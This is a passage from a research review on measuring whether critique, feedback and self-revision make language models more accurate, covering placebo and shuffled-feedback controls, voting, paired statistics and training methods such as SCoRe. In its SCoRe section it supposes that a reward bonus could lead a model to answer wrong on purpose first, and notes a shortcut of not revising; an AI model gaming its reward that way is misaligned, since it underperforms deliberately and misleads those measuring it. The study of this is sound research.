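If discussion harms a vote by spreading errors, agents could receive feedback without reading one another's answers. *SEPAL* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system and provides the best evidence that feedback can add something to a vote. The system has three teams, each with a reviser and a critic. One team derives its answer directly, one grounds it in evidence, and one re-solves the problem to verify it. Each critic comments on four successive drafts, and no team sees another's work. A vote among the three final answers decides the result.

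Ren and colleagues kept this vote and compared versions with and without critics. With Llama-3-8B, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 71.95% when the teams voted on their initial answers and 76.35% when they voted on answers revised with guidance from an untrained critic. Averaged over five models, accuracy rose from 72.3% to 75.7%, and it improved in 23 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. Both versions counted three votes, so the number of votes can't explain the gain.

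However, the teams with critics did more work. They wrote 15 answers and 12 critiques per question, while the teams without critics wrote three answers. If each revision had been just a fresh attempt, the vote would have stayed at about the same accuracy, so the revisers must have used something in the earlier text, which could have been the critic's comments or their own previous answer. The experiment did not test revision without a critic, and Bertalanič and Fortuna's results show how much that alone can achieve. It also did not test a vote over 15 initial answers. Ren and colleagues list comparisons at equal compute among the tests still needed.

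In their fully trained system, one round of feedback changed the vote from wrong to right on 6.5% of questions and from right to wrong on 3.2%. Since baseline accuracy was 72.6%, feedback corrected about 24% of the wrong votes and corrupted about 4.4% of the right ones. That correction rate is well above the rate needed to break even. Three more rounds added only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, because new corruptions cancelled most of the new corrections.

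In the final system, the three teams averaged 74.4% and their vote scored 76.3%. Voting added about 1.9 points, about half the 3.7 points gained from the full process of criticism and revision. Choi and colleagues found that voting added more than discussion, but their agents read one another's answers and had no separate critic. This difference is consistent with the idea that keeping feedback private preserves the value of a vote. A direct test would let the same trained teams read one another's work, which Ren and colleagues didn't do.

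### When to overrule the majority

Discussion also leaves a record of who changed position and why, which might help to pick the final answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions and then debate for two rounds. The models ended in a two-to-one split on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them (25.5%). Majority vote scored 74.3% across all the questions. A rule that sided with the lone model only when it was right would have scored 84.3%.

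Always siding with the minority in two-to-one splits would lower accuracy, because it would correct 175 answers but make at least 235 correct ones wrong. The vote was right on about 1,303 questions, and at most 1,068 of those could have been outside these splits, so the majority must have been right in at least 235 of them.

He and colleagues instead trained a small classifier on 22 features of the debate log. Some describe behaviour, such as whether the lone agent kept its position throughout, whether it brought new arguments, and how many members of the majority had switched sides. They reason that a majority deserves less trust if its members mostly endorsed one another while a consistent minority kept adding evidence. Eight other features come from GPT-4o, which rated the quality of each side's reasoning without knowing the right answer.

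When the classifier overruled the majority, it corrected a wrong answer 81.2% of the time and replaced a right one the rest of the time. It raised accuracy on all six benchmarks. A language model that read the same logs and chose a side recovered more of the minority's right answers, but overturned so many right majorities that accuracy fell. He and colleagues suggest that this judge missed the same errors as the debaters.

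The classifier's advantage may be smaller in practice. He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark to maximise the net gain, which requires labelled questions from the same source and tends to inflate the result. The 25.5% figure also concerns votes taken after debate, when some agents may already have abandoned correct answers. A vote on the initial answers would have counted those answers.

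## Separating feedback from fresh attempts and from comparing answers

A system that criticises an answer, revises it and then takes a vote changes several things at once. The model tries the question again, sees an earlier answer and reads extra text that it may learn from, and the vote can also raise accuracy. To measure what one part contributes, researchers need a control version of the system that leaves out only that part.

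### What each control removes

In the pen example from the first section, the model answered "8" and the critic pointed out that 8 packs were too few. The table shows what the model would receive in place of that feedback under each control.

| Control | What the model receives | What the control accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | The question alone | Trying again |
| Old answer alone | The question, the answer "8" and a request to try again | Trying again with the earlier answer in view |
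| Placebo feedback | The question, the answer "8" and a remark such as "Make sure the answer meets every requirement" | The presence of extra text, and any hint that the answer is wrong |
| Shuffled feedback | The question, the answer "8" and real feedback on a problem about trains | The style, length and vocabulary of real feedback |
| Comparison step without feedback | Several fresh attempts, from which a vote or a judge picks one | Choosing among answers |

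Fresh attempts raise the score only when something picks out the right ones, such as a vote, a judge or program tests. Programming experiments often count a task as solved if any attempt passes its tests, so the fair comparison for a loop with four revisions is four fresh attempts.

No placebo is perfectly neutral. A general reminder to check every requirement may help the model find errors, which would make real feedback look less valuable than it is. Shuffled feedback, which was written for a different problem, may mislead the model and make real feedback look more valuable than it is.

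### Failed programs and test results

One programming experiment combined most of these controls. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested three small open models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on Python tasks from the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ benchmarks. The experiment covered 290 model-task pairs in which the model had already written eight programs and none had passed the task's public tests.

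Each model then wrote four new programs per case under each of five conditions. A case counted as solved if at least one of the four passed both the public tests and a further set that no prompt included. In two conditions, the model saw up to six tests that an earlier program had failed. In the placebo condition, İşcan replaced these tests with the same number of generic requirements and kept the program and layout the same.

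| What the model saw besides the task | Average prompt length (characters) | Cases solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempts) | 406 | 26 |
| A failed program | 1,290 | 8 |
| Failed tests, without the program | 655 | 15 |
| A failed program and its failed tests | 1,483 | 26 |
| The same failed program and generic requirements (placebo) | 1,476 | 11 |

The model solved 15 more cases with the facts than with the placebo. It solved 22 cases only with the facts and 7 only with the placebo. If the facts made no difference, each of these 29 cases would be equally likely to favour either condition, and a split at least this uneven in favour of the facts would occur about 0.4% of the time. This calculation is McNemar's test, which ignores cases that the model solved in both conditions or in neither.

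With both the failed program and the facts, the model solved 26 cases, the same number as with fresh attempts. With the failed program alone it solved only 8, so adding the facts just made up for the loss from showing the program. The tie doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.4 percentage points in favour of fresh attempts to 4.4 points in favour of the feedback.

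The two methods also solved mostly different cases. Together they solved 46, only six of which were solved by both. A system might therefore gain by using both methods. However, two separate batches of fresh attempts would also solve different cases, and İşcan did not run a second batch for comparison.

In a later test, İşcan added a sixth condition to find out why showing the model its failed program did harm. The model received the instruction that had accompanied the program, to write a corrected and different solution, but no code. It solved 23 cases, compared with 26 for fresh attempts and 8 when it saw the program. The instruction therefore explains little of the harm. The rest could come from the code itself or from the much longer prompt, and separating the two would require a test with filler text as long as the program.

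The advantage of facts over placebo is not well established either. On another 60 unsolved cases, two more were solved with the placebo than with the facts, though so few cases are weak evidence of which is better. After the main run, İşcan also noticed that feedback had beaten fresh attempts by ten cases among the 109 in which the best earlier program already passed at least a third of the public tests. In a new run on 69 such cases, feedback beat fresh attempts by six cases, which could be chance (p = 0.07), and beat the placebo by only one. More detailed feedback, which listed the program's actual output next to the expected output, also beat its placebo by one case.

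### Anchoring to failed code

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, found a similar disadvantage to showing a model its failed program. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, wrote one program for each of the 378 tasks in MBPP+. When a program failed, the model had up to eight more attempts. In one condition it started afresh each time, and in another it saw its latest program with a notice that the program was incorrect. Two further conditions added the test output, and one also asked the model to diagnose the failure in words before rewriting. Verma calls the notice a placebo, but it adds so little text that this condition mainly tests the effect of showing the old answer alone.

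| Model | First program | Fresh attempts | Failed program and notice | Failed program and test output | Test output and written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56.6% | 74.9% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 77.8% | 70.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | 70.9% | 82.0% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 82.8% |

In the first row, the effect of test output depends on the control. It seems to add 12.2 points compared with the first program, but it lowers the score by 6.1 points compared with the same number of fresh attempts. Compared with the bare notice, the output added nothing for the smallest model, 2.6 points for the middle one and 0.8 for the largest, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

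Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, meaning that a model shown its failed program tends to make small edits and keep the same faulty approach. To measure this, Verma compared the text of each program with that of the previous attempt. When the model could see that attempt, between 33% and 68% of programs were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Asking for a written diagnosis reduced the similarity somewhat. It also used 345,000 output tokens with the smallest model, compared with 63,000 for fresh attempts, and solved fewer tasks.

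Adding two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt had no detectable effect, so Verma concludes that the harm comes from the model's own failed attempt and not from longer prompts in general. This evidence is indirect because the examples were correct programs for different tasks, and Verma measured their effect on first attempts, not on retries. Verma also didn't test a wrong program written by another model for the same task, which might anchor the reviser just as strongly.

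Seeing the failed program lowered scores most for the models whose first programs were worst. With two DeepSeek models included, the correlation between first-attempt accuracy and the change in score was 0.96. Verma interprets this as the harm from committing to a bad first attempt, but part of the relationship is arithmetic, because a weaker model has more failed tasks on which to lose points. As a share of the tasks each model had to retry, the loss was 17% for the weakest model, between 14% and 18% for the Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 11% for the larger DeepSeek model and 7% for the largest Qwen model. The loss is still smaller for the stronger models, but it falls much less steeply than the correlation suggests.

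The two experiments disagree less than they seem to about whether test results help once the model has seen its failed program, because İşcan counted only unsolved cases while Verma's percentages cover all tasks. Verma's 2.6-point gain for the middle model equals about 6.5% of the tasks it retried, close to the additional 5.2% of cases solved with test results in İşcan's main run. Verma's smallest model gained exactly zero, which is harder to reconcile with İşcan's result.

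Both studies used small models, and the penalty nearly vanished at 7 billion parameters, so neither is good evidence that current frontier models do better with fresh attempts. In *VERITAS*, which used newer and more capable models, the feedback helped a little. The programming experiments had models revise only programs that had failed, so they don't measure how often the same feedback would lead a model to break a working one.

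### Shuffled feedback

Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made early use of shuffled feedback in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, which tested whether models could detect lies in the board game Diplomacy. GPT-3 labelled messages in a conversation as lies and explained its choices. GPT-4 wrote feedback on these choices and then revised them. The revised answers had an F1 score for lies 39% higher than when GPT-4 answered directly.

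Banerjee and colleagues ran two controls in 2023. In one, they replaced the feedback with the words "No feedback." GPT-4 then did only slightly better than GPT-3's original choices, so seeing those choices and trying again explains little of the gain. In the other, they gave GPT-4 feedback it had written about different conversations. GPT-4 again did much worse than with the right feedback, so the benefit depended on matching the feedback to the conversation.

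The shuffled version probably exaggerates that benefit. The feedback often referred to messages by number, so feedback from another conversation could point GPT-4 to a truthful message. The drop would then reflect both the loss of useful information and the harm from false information. Also, all 102 conversations came from a single game.

In a second study, *Form, Not Content?*, İşcan (2026) tested a system that learns which kinds of error a model makes and adapts its repair prompts to them. İşcan decided in advance to credit the content of the feedback only if the system beat three alternatives by set margins: a version that stopped learning during the test, a placebo with the error information removed, and shuffled feedback borrowed from other cases.

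On 40 hard cases, the real system solved 10 and the placebo solved 12, judged by the public tests alone. The real system beat the version that had stopped learning by the required margin, so without the placebo, the result could have been taken as evidence that the error information helped. İşcan also trained the model on error information instead of placing it in the prompt. The trained and untrained models each solved 8 cases, and a model trained on the same information shuffled between tasks solved 10. A difference of two cases in 40 is too small to show that the placebos were better, but neither experiment showed the advantage over a placebo that useful error information should have produced.

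Shuffling can also scramble only the details of feedback while keeping it about the right question. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026), models wrote test inputs meant to expose faulty programs. After each round, real feedback listed which faulty programs each input had exposed and which were still undetected. The placebo feedback gave the same number of detections but assigned them to inputs at random, so a model could still tell how well it was doing overall, but not which inputs had worked.

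On 138 tasks, real feedback led the placebo by 2.0 percentage points with a 7-billion-parameter model (95% interval 0.1 to 3.9) and by 0.3 points with a 9-billion-parameter one (−1.4 to 2.03). Before running the models, Liang and colleagues had chosen 2 points as the smallest difference that would matter. They would claim that feedback helped only if the whole interval lay above 2 points, and that it made no meaningful difference only if the whole interval lay between −2 and 2. Neither result met either condition.

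Real feedback and the placebo sometimes produced different numbers of usable tests. When Liang and colleagues kept equal numbers from each, the differences became −0.3 and 0.8 points. This adjustment could hide a benefit, because feedback may work partly by helping the model write more usable tests.

### When a model reads several answers

Some systems show a model several candidate answers and ask it for a final one. If every candidate is wrong and the final answer is right, the model may have combined sound steps from several candidates, or it may have ignored them and solved the problem from scratch. Farmanfarmaian (2026) separated these explanations in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* by giving the same model the same problem without the candidates.

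The experiment used Qwen3-4B and 60 problems from two mathematics competitions. Farmanfarmaian assembled 472 sets of four candidate solutions and used the labels to sort the sets by how many candidates were right. The model received the solutions, received only their final answers, or made a fresh attempt. The vote was the most common answer in the set.

| Right candidates in the set | Model reads the solutions | Model reads only the answers | Fresh attempt | Vote |
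|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 18.6% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 53.9% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 71.0% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

When all the candidates were wrong, the model still reached the right answer 15.5% of the time. A fresh attempt succeeded 27.7% of the time, so on balance the wrong candidates lowered accuracy. Without the fresh attempt as a control, the 15.5% could be mistaken for evidence that the model had built a right answer from wrong ones.

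One possible reason is that the model did less work of its own. It wrote about 1,700 tokens on average when all the candidates were wrong, compared with 8,300 in a fresh attempt, although both conditions had the same output limit. Irrelevant candidates also lowered accuracy. When Farmanfarmaian replaced the candidates with solutions of about the same length to other problems, accuracy was 12.7%, compared with 17.3% for the relevant wrong solutions and 29.1% for fresh attempts in the same rerun. More than half of the wrong answers in this placebo condition matched an answer to one of the unrelated problems.

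When two or more candidates were right, the model did much better by reading the solutions than by making a fresh attempt. The simplest explanation is that it selected one of the right answers, which a vote could do without generating any more text. The vote scored 7.3 points higher than the model, although the difference could be due to chance. When exactly one candidate was right, the model did far better than the vote. It also averaged 24 points more than a fresh attempt, but that lead was not consistent enough across problems to be statistically significant.

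The model can combine partial results when a task requires it. In a separate test, each answer was the sum of two numbers, and each number appeared in a different wrong candidate. The model solved 76.7% of these problems when it saw the candidates and none when it didn't. The test shows that the method can detect when the model combines partial results, but not how often the model combines steps on competition problems.

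It is also unclear whether seeing the candidates' reasoning helped more than seeing their answers alone. In a rerun, reading full solutions initially had a 16-point advantage in the sets with two or more right candidates. But the scoring program had taken the first answer in each response, which was sometimes an intermediate value. When Farmanfarmaian scored the last answer instead, the advantage fell to less than one point. The harm from all-wrong candidates persisted under both scoring rules, but that result rests on one small model and about 20 problems for which the two conditions differed.

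These figures can't be averaged into an overall effect, because Farmanfarmaian chose how many sets of each kind to include. In ordinary use, nobody would know which row of the table applied to a given question.

### Comparing decisions with and without feedback

A comparison step can also contrast decisions made with feedback and those made without it. Sun, Zuo and colleagues (2025) used this method in *CausalAbstain* to help models decide when to withhold an answer. They tested it on multiple-choice questions in eight languages, including some with little training data, such as Nepali and Kannada.

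The model first answers the question. It then judges three times, without feedback, whether its answer is true or false. Next, it writes a paragraph of feedback on the answer and judges the answer again in light of that feedback, also three times. The method converts each group of three verdicts into a probability that the answer is true. If s is the share of "true" verdicts, the probability is

P = e^s / (e^s + e^(1 − s))

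Three "true" verdicts give a probability of 0.73, two give 0.58, one gives 0.42 and none gives 0.27. The formula keeps the probability away from zero and one because three verdicts are weak evidence.

The method then calculates two quantities with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical:

direct effect = JSD(verdicts without feedback, coin toss)

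indirect effect = JSD(verdicts with feedback, verdicts without feedback)

The direct effect measures how firmly the model judges its answer without feedback. The indirect effect measures how far the feedback moves that judgement. If the direct effect is at least as large as the indirect effect, the method uses the majority verdict made without feedback. Otherwise, it uses the majority verdict made with feedback. If the majority verdict is "false", the model withholds its answer.

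Suppose all three verdicts without feedback are "true", which gives a direct effect of 0.041 bits. If the verdicts with feedback are "true", "true" and "false", the indirect effect is 0.018 bits, less than the direct effect, so the method ignores the feedback and keeps the answer. If they are "false", "false" and "true", the indirect effect is 0.074 bits, more than the direct effect, so the method uses the feedback and withholds the answer.

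Sun and colleagues give an example of each outcome. On a question about the meaning of collective security, one of three pieces of feedback wrongly supported another option, and the method kept the right answer. On a question about complex numbers, two of the three pieces of feedback correctly identified the answer as wrong, and the method withheld it.

In both examples, a simple majority of the verdicts made with feedback would have given the same result, and this is true in general. To change the majority from "true" to "false", feedback has to move the probability from above 0.5 to below it. The new probability is then further from the starting point than 0.5 is, so the indirect effect exceeds the direct one. The rule therefore never rejects feedback that would change the decision.

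A multilingual version collects feedback in several related languages, with three verdicts for each. If feedback in any language has an indirect effect larger than the direct effect, the method takes a majority vote over the verdicts from all the languages. Otherwise, it follows the verdicts made without feedback. This version has the same problem, because when no language passes the test, every language's majority already agrees with the decision made without feedback.

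Sun and colleagues removed parts of the multilingual version in four ablations. The first ignores feedback. The second uses only the verdicts made with feedback. The third skips the comparison of effects and pools all verdicts, with and without feedback, into one vote. The fourth drops the aggregation over languages and uses only the languages where the indirect effect was larger. The table shows how often the model kept a right answer or withheld a wrong one.

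| Version | Aya-13B, M-MMLU | Aya-13B, M-Hellaswag | ChatGPT, M-MMLU | ChatGPT, M-Hellaswag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.5% | 61.2% | 56.7% | 58.3% | 57.7% |
| No feedback | 49.9% | 57.7% | 53.6% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Feedback only | 52.2% | 60.5% | 55.0% | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| No comparison | 52.0% | 61.2% | 55.6% | 55.5% | 56.1% |
| No aggregation over languages | 53.6% | 55.3% | 55.5% | 55.2% | 54.9% |

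If every verdict is a readable "true" or "false", the full method and the feedback-only version should make identical decisions. On M-Hellaswag, a test of everyday knowledge, their scores are identical in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and language. In the other five, the full method scores 1.3 points higher on average, but this gap needs another explanation, such as unreadable verdicts or random variation between separate runs, and is not evidence that comparing the two effects improves decisions.

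Skipping the comparison lowers the average score by about 1.6 points according to these figures, although Sun and colleagues report 3.7 points in their text. This ablation also changes the vote by adding the verdicts made without feedback, which were less accurate.

Without aggregation, the method uses only the feedback that moved the model's judgement the most, and it scores 2.8 points lower on average than with a vote over all the feedback. This is consistent with a basic weakness of the indirect effect, which measures how strongly feedback influences a decision but not whether it does so in the right direction, so a persuasive false objection would also have a large indirect effect.

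The model scored 3.2 points higher on average when it used feedback alone than when it ignored feedback, but this gain may not come from the content of the feedback. The model gave three immediate verdicts without feedback, but three per language with it, each after writing a paragraph, so it had more votes and more room to reason. A suitable control would have the model write a paragraph of the same length about the topic without assessing the answer, and then give the same number of verdicts.

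### A complete design

A full experiment would measure revision and voting together, with a control for each. The accuracies in this table are invented to show how to interpret such an experiment.

| Condition | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer | 70% |
| A second fresh attempt | 70% |
| Revision after placebo feedback | 68% |
| Revision after real feedback | 74% |
| Vote over fresh attempts | 77% |
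| Vote over revised answers, same budget | 78% |

The feedback's content raises accuracy by 6 points, from 68 with placebo feedback to 74 with real feedback. Exposure, which includes seeing the old answer, reading extra text and being asked to revise, lowers accuracy by 2 points, from 70 for a fresh attempt to 68 for the placebo revision. Together, content and exposure make one revised answer 4 points more accurate than one fresh attempt.

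The practical gain from feedback is only 1 point, the difference between the two votes. Each revised answer requires an initial answer, a piece of feedback and a revision. If these are about equally long, a vote over three revised answers uses as much output as a vote over nine fresh attempts. The revised answers are individually more accurate, but the vote over fresh attempts includes three times as many answers. Comparing only the first and last rows of the table would make the gain from feedback appear to be 8 points.

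Three more conditions would help explain the result. Showing the old answer without placebo text would separate the effect of seeing that answer from the effect of the placebo text. Shuffled feedback would test whether the placebo had been too helpful or too unlike real feedback. The published tests of *SEPAL* also leave open whether the final point came from the feedback's content or from revision in general, which a vote over answers revised after placebo feedback would show.

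The placebo and the real feedback should be tested on the same initial answers, including both right and wrong ones. Suppose 700 of 1,000 answers are right at the start. Revision with the placebo corrects 30 wrong answers and changes 50 right ones to wrong, which leaves 680 right. Real feedback could reach 740 by correcting 90 and spoiling 50, or by correcting 60 and spoiling 20. Either way, the content of the feedback adds 6 percentage points over the placebo. In the first case, the whole gain comes from correcting more wrong answers, but in the second, half of it comes from spoiling fewer right ones.

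The researchers should use ground-truth labels only to score the finished answers. Labels or program tests are safer for scoring than a judge, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that a judge may not notice when an error has been fixed.

### Paired tests and sample size

Every condition should cover the same questions, so that the analysis can use the questions that one condition gets right and another gets wrong. If, out of 1,000 questions, 110 are right only with real feedback and 50 only with the placebo, the 6-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). If only the vote over revised answers is right on 60 questions, and only the vote over fresh attempts is right on 50, the difference is the 1-point practical gain, but a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 39% of the time.

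The approximate number of questions needed is

n = 7.85 · d / Δ²

where d is the share of questions on which the two conditions disagree and Δ is the true difference in accuracy. The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the usual 5% level.

| Effect | Invented difference | Invented disagreement | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 6 points | 16% | about 350 |
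| Exposure | 2 points | 14% | about 2,700 |
| Practical gain | 1 point | 11% | about 8,600 |

An experiment can therefore be large enough to show that the content of feedback matters but far too small to show that feedback is worth using. Before the main run of the first study, İşcan estimated a 72% chance of detecting the harm from the failed program and an 83% chance of detecting the benefit of code plus facts over code alone. If the true effects were half as large as expected, those chances would drop to between 16% and 38%.

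The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Several answers to one question, whether from one model or several, provide less information than the same number of answers to separate questions. İşcan's 290 cases came from 202 tasks, so a supplementary analysis resampled whole tasks. Farmanfarmaian averaged the results for each problem before testing them, which reduced 220 all-wrong sets to 55 problems.

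A statistically nonsignificant result also doesn't show that feedback makes no difference. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval for the practical gain in the invented example would be about −1 to +3 points. To claim that feedback adds nothing useful, researchers need to set a margin in advance, as Liang and colleagues did, and collect enough questions for the whole interval to fall within it.

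## Can training, or a rule for when to revise, make feedback reliable?

Developers who have measured a feedback loop's correction and corruption rates can limit its use to cases where those rates predict a gain. They can also train the critic or the reviser to try to improve the rates.

### A rule for when to revise

The break-even condition supplies a simple rule: revise only if c/γ is greater than p0/(1 − p0). Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, arrived at the same rule and tested models that repeatedly revised their own answers. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH (a set of competition problems) and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer). Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed the same for o4-mini. GPT-5 and four other models lost accuracy. (That makes eight models, although Liu and Meng give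 the total as seven.)

The models that avoided a loss all had corruption rates below 0.5%. The threshold is this low because their baseline accuracy was high. If a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, a corruption rate of 0.5% makes about five right answers wrong, so the model has to correct about five of its 50 errors, or 10%, to maintain its accuracy. At a corruption rate of 2%, it loses 19 right answers and has to correct 38% of its errors. A model that starts with only 600 right answers loses 12 at the same 2% rate and has to correct just 3% of its errors. The 0.5% threshold therefore applies to accurate models and isn't a general limit. In Zhang's experiment, Llama-3.1-8B gained accuracy despite a far higher corruption rate because its baseline was so low.

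Stronger models may also correct a smaller share of their errors, so revision improves their accuracy only if it corrupts even fewer correct answers. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2025) found that a stronger model corrected 16.7% of its errors and a weaker one 26.8%. With a baseline accuracy of 95%, a correction rate of 16.7% can offset a corruption rate of at most 0.9%, whereas with a baseline of 70%, a correction rate of 26.8% can offset up to 11.5%.

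Liu and Meng then tried to lower the corruption rate with a "verify-first" prompt, which has the model check its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A 2% rate can't remove more than two points in one round, so the original loss probably built up over several rounds. The prompt made almost no difference to models already below the boundary.

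This is good evidence that corruption caused GPT-4o-mini's loss. But the gain was only 0.2 points, or two extra right answers per 1,000, so the model would have done almost as well without revising. Liu and Meng suggest that prompts can suppress corruption, while a higher correction rate probably requires training. They also tested a method that uses the model's confidence to decide when to stop. It prevented harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points.

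Checking first can also be part of the initial prompt. *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch* (2025) proposes giving the model a random or trivial answer along with the question and asking it to check that answer before solving the problem. The idea is that checking works backwards from an answer and may reveal something that ordinary reasoning misses. If this helps, a fair test of verify-first revision would start from an initial answer that was also produced with a verify-first prompt.

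Another safeguard is to undo bad revisions. *CyberCorrect* (2026) describes a loop that classifies the error, chooses a matching repair prompt, and can roll back to an earlier answer. Without a known correct answer, though, a rollback is only as reliable as the system's judgement of which answer is better.

### Whether measured rates carry over

Correction and corruption rates measured on one set of questions may not hold on another. Reitich tested this with the arithmetic problems on which Mistral saw Llama 3.2's worked solutions. The problems had five depths of nesting. Reitich measured both rates on two sets of problems and used the rates to predict accuracy on a third.

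When the third set had the same mix of depths, predictions from pooled rates were off by only 0.8 points on average, partly because errors at some depths offset errors at others. When Reitich reweighted the third set so that only one depth counted, the average error rose to 7.1 points, and the error at the worst depth averaged 14.1. Using separate rates for each depth reduced these figures to 3.8 and 9.9.

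Even rough predictions are enough to rule out a step that does a lot of harm. With the models' roles reversed, the measured rates predicted a loss at every depth, so the rule never showed Llama 3.2 the weaker model's solutions. Accuracy stayed at 84.9% instead of falling to 64.9%.

The rule helped much less on GSM8K, where a judge chose between two answers. Reitich compared six features of the problem text and found that the number of sentences best separated problems where the judge helped from those where it did harm. Skipping the judge on problems with six or more sentences would have saved three answers out of 1,319, and Reitich chose this feature using the same data.

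A developer therefore needs labelled questions similar to those the system will receive, and many of them if baseline accuracy is high. For example, to be 95% confident that the corruption rate is below 0.5%, the developer would have to test revision on about 600 right answers and find none corrupted, since 0.995^600 is about 0.05.

### Training a model to revise

An obvious way to train a reviser is to collect good revisions and have the model imitate them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, showed why this often fails. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer and revise MATH problems, then trained it on different selections of the results. The table gives accuracy on 500 test problems, with c and γ calculated from the published figures. The last row shows their own method, SCoRe.

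| Training | First answer | Revised answer | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers that stay right | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones, plus right answers that stay right | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
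| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |

Training only on successful corrections made the model more likely to change both right and wrong answers. Adding examples of right answers that stay right made the model change fewer right answers to wrong ones, but halved the rate at which it corrected wrong answers. In the paired version, adding these examples eliminated both kinds of change.

Kumar and colleagues identify two causes. First, the training examples contain the original model's mistakes, while the trained model makes different ones. With paired examples, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of mistakes but worse at correcting its own. Second, the model can take a shortcut by giving its best answer first and then repeating it with trivial edits.

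In reinforcement learning, the model practises on its own answers and receives a reward for right ones, which removes the mismatch between its mistakes and those in the training examples. The model can still take the shortcut of not revising, because a right answer left unchanged receives the same reward as a successful correction. When Kumar and colleagues tried ordinary reinforcement learning, the first and second answers both improved, but the gap between them didn't grow.

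SCoRe has two stages. The first rewards right answers on the second attempt, with a penalty that keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. Since the first answer can hardly improve, the model has to earn its reward by revising. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α · (r2 − r1)

Here r1 and r2 are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for keeping a right one, 0 for staying wrong and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

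With these reward values, a wrong first answer followed by a right one gets a higher reward than two right answers, so the model could learn to get the first answer wrong. There was no sign of this on MATH, where first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus. On HumanEval, a programming test, first-attempt accuracy was 53.7% before training and 52.4% after, a difference of about two problems.

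On MATH, revision raised accuracy by 4.4 points for the model trained with SCoRe and lowered it by 11.2 points for the original model. The reported improvement of 15.6 points is the difference between the two, so most of it comes from revision no longer lowering accuracy. On HumanEval, revision added 12.2 points after training and 3.0 before. Kumar and colleagues also trained a model only to get its first answer right, which provides a more demanding comparison. That model scored 61.8% on MATH without revision, 2.6 points below SCoRe's revised answers. SCoRe involves no written critique, because the second attempt follows a fixed instruction that there might be an error. The result is therefore evidence about learning to reconsider an answer, but little evidence about learning to use a critic's comments.

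Imitation can work better when the training data is formatted differently. Yang and colleagues found that models trained this way kept more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than models trained with ordinary fine-tuning.

*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also rewards the change from one answer to the next, but trains the reviser to respond to a critic. The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for making a right one wrong. During training, the feedback randomly opposes the answer, supports it or neutrally asks for a check. It gives no facts about the question. The reviser can't earn a high reward by always obeying objections, because whether the feedback objects is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

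When Qwen3.5-9B was rewarded for right final answers, revision became no more useful on three science benchmarks. Revised answers scored 0.2 points higher than first answers, and corrections and corruptions rose by about the same amount. Rewarding the change between the first and revised answers instead raised the gain to 4.2 points, and further adjustments raised it to 6.4. The final model had a correction rate of about 15% and a corruption rate of 3.6%, compared with 5% and 6% for the untrained model. The feedback had no content, so these results show that training can make a reviser steadier under pressure, but not that the reviser can tell a sound argument from an unsound one.

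### Critics rewarded for better revisions

A critic can also learn from how its feedback changes the next answer. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a programming critic this way. The critic first learned to imitate critiques written with access to test results. It then wrote several critiques of each program, and a reviser that stayed unchanged during training used each critique to revise the program. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

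Training favours critiques that do better than the others for the same program. Each critique's advantage is

A = (R − μ)/σ

where R is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group. If one critique out of four leads to a working program, its advantage is 1.73 and that of the others is −0.58. If all four succeed or all four fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

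The next table shows results on CodeContests, a set of hard programming problems, with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser. The critic had no access to the tests. Without revision, the reviser solved 7.9% of problems.

| Critic | Solved after one round | c | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-Coder | 8.4% | 2.5% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 10.7% | 5.3% | 26% |
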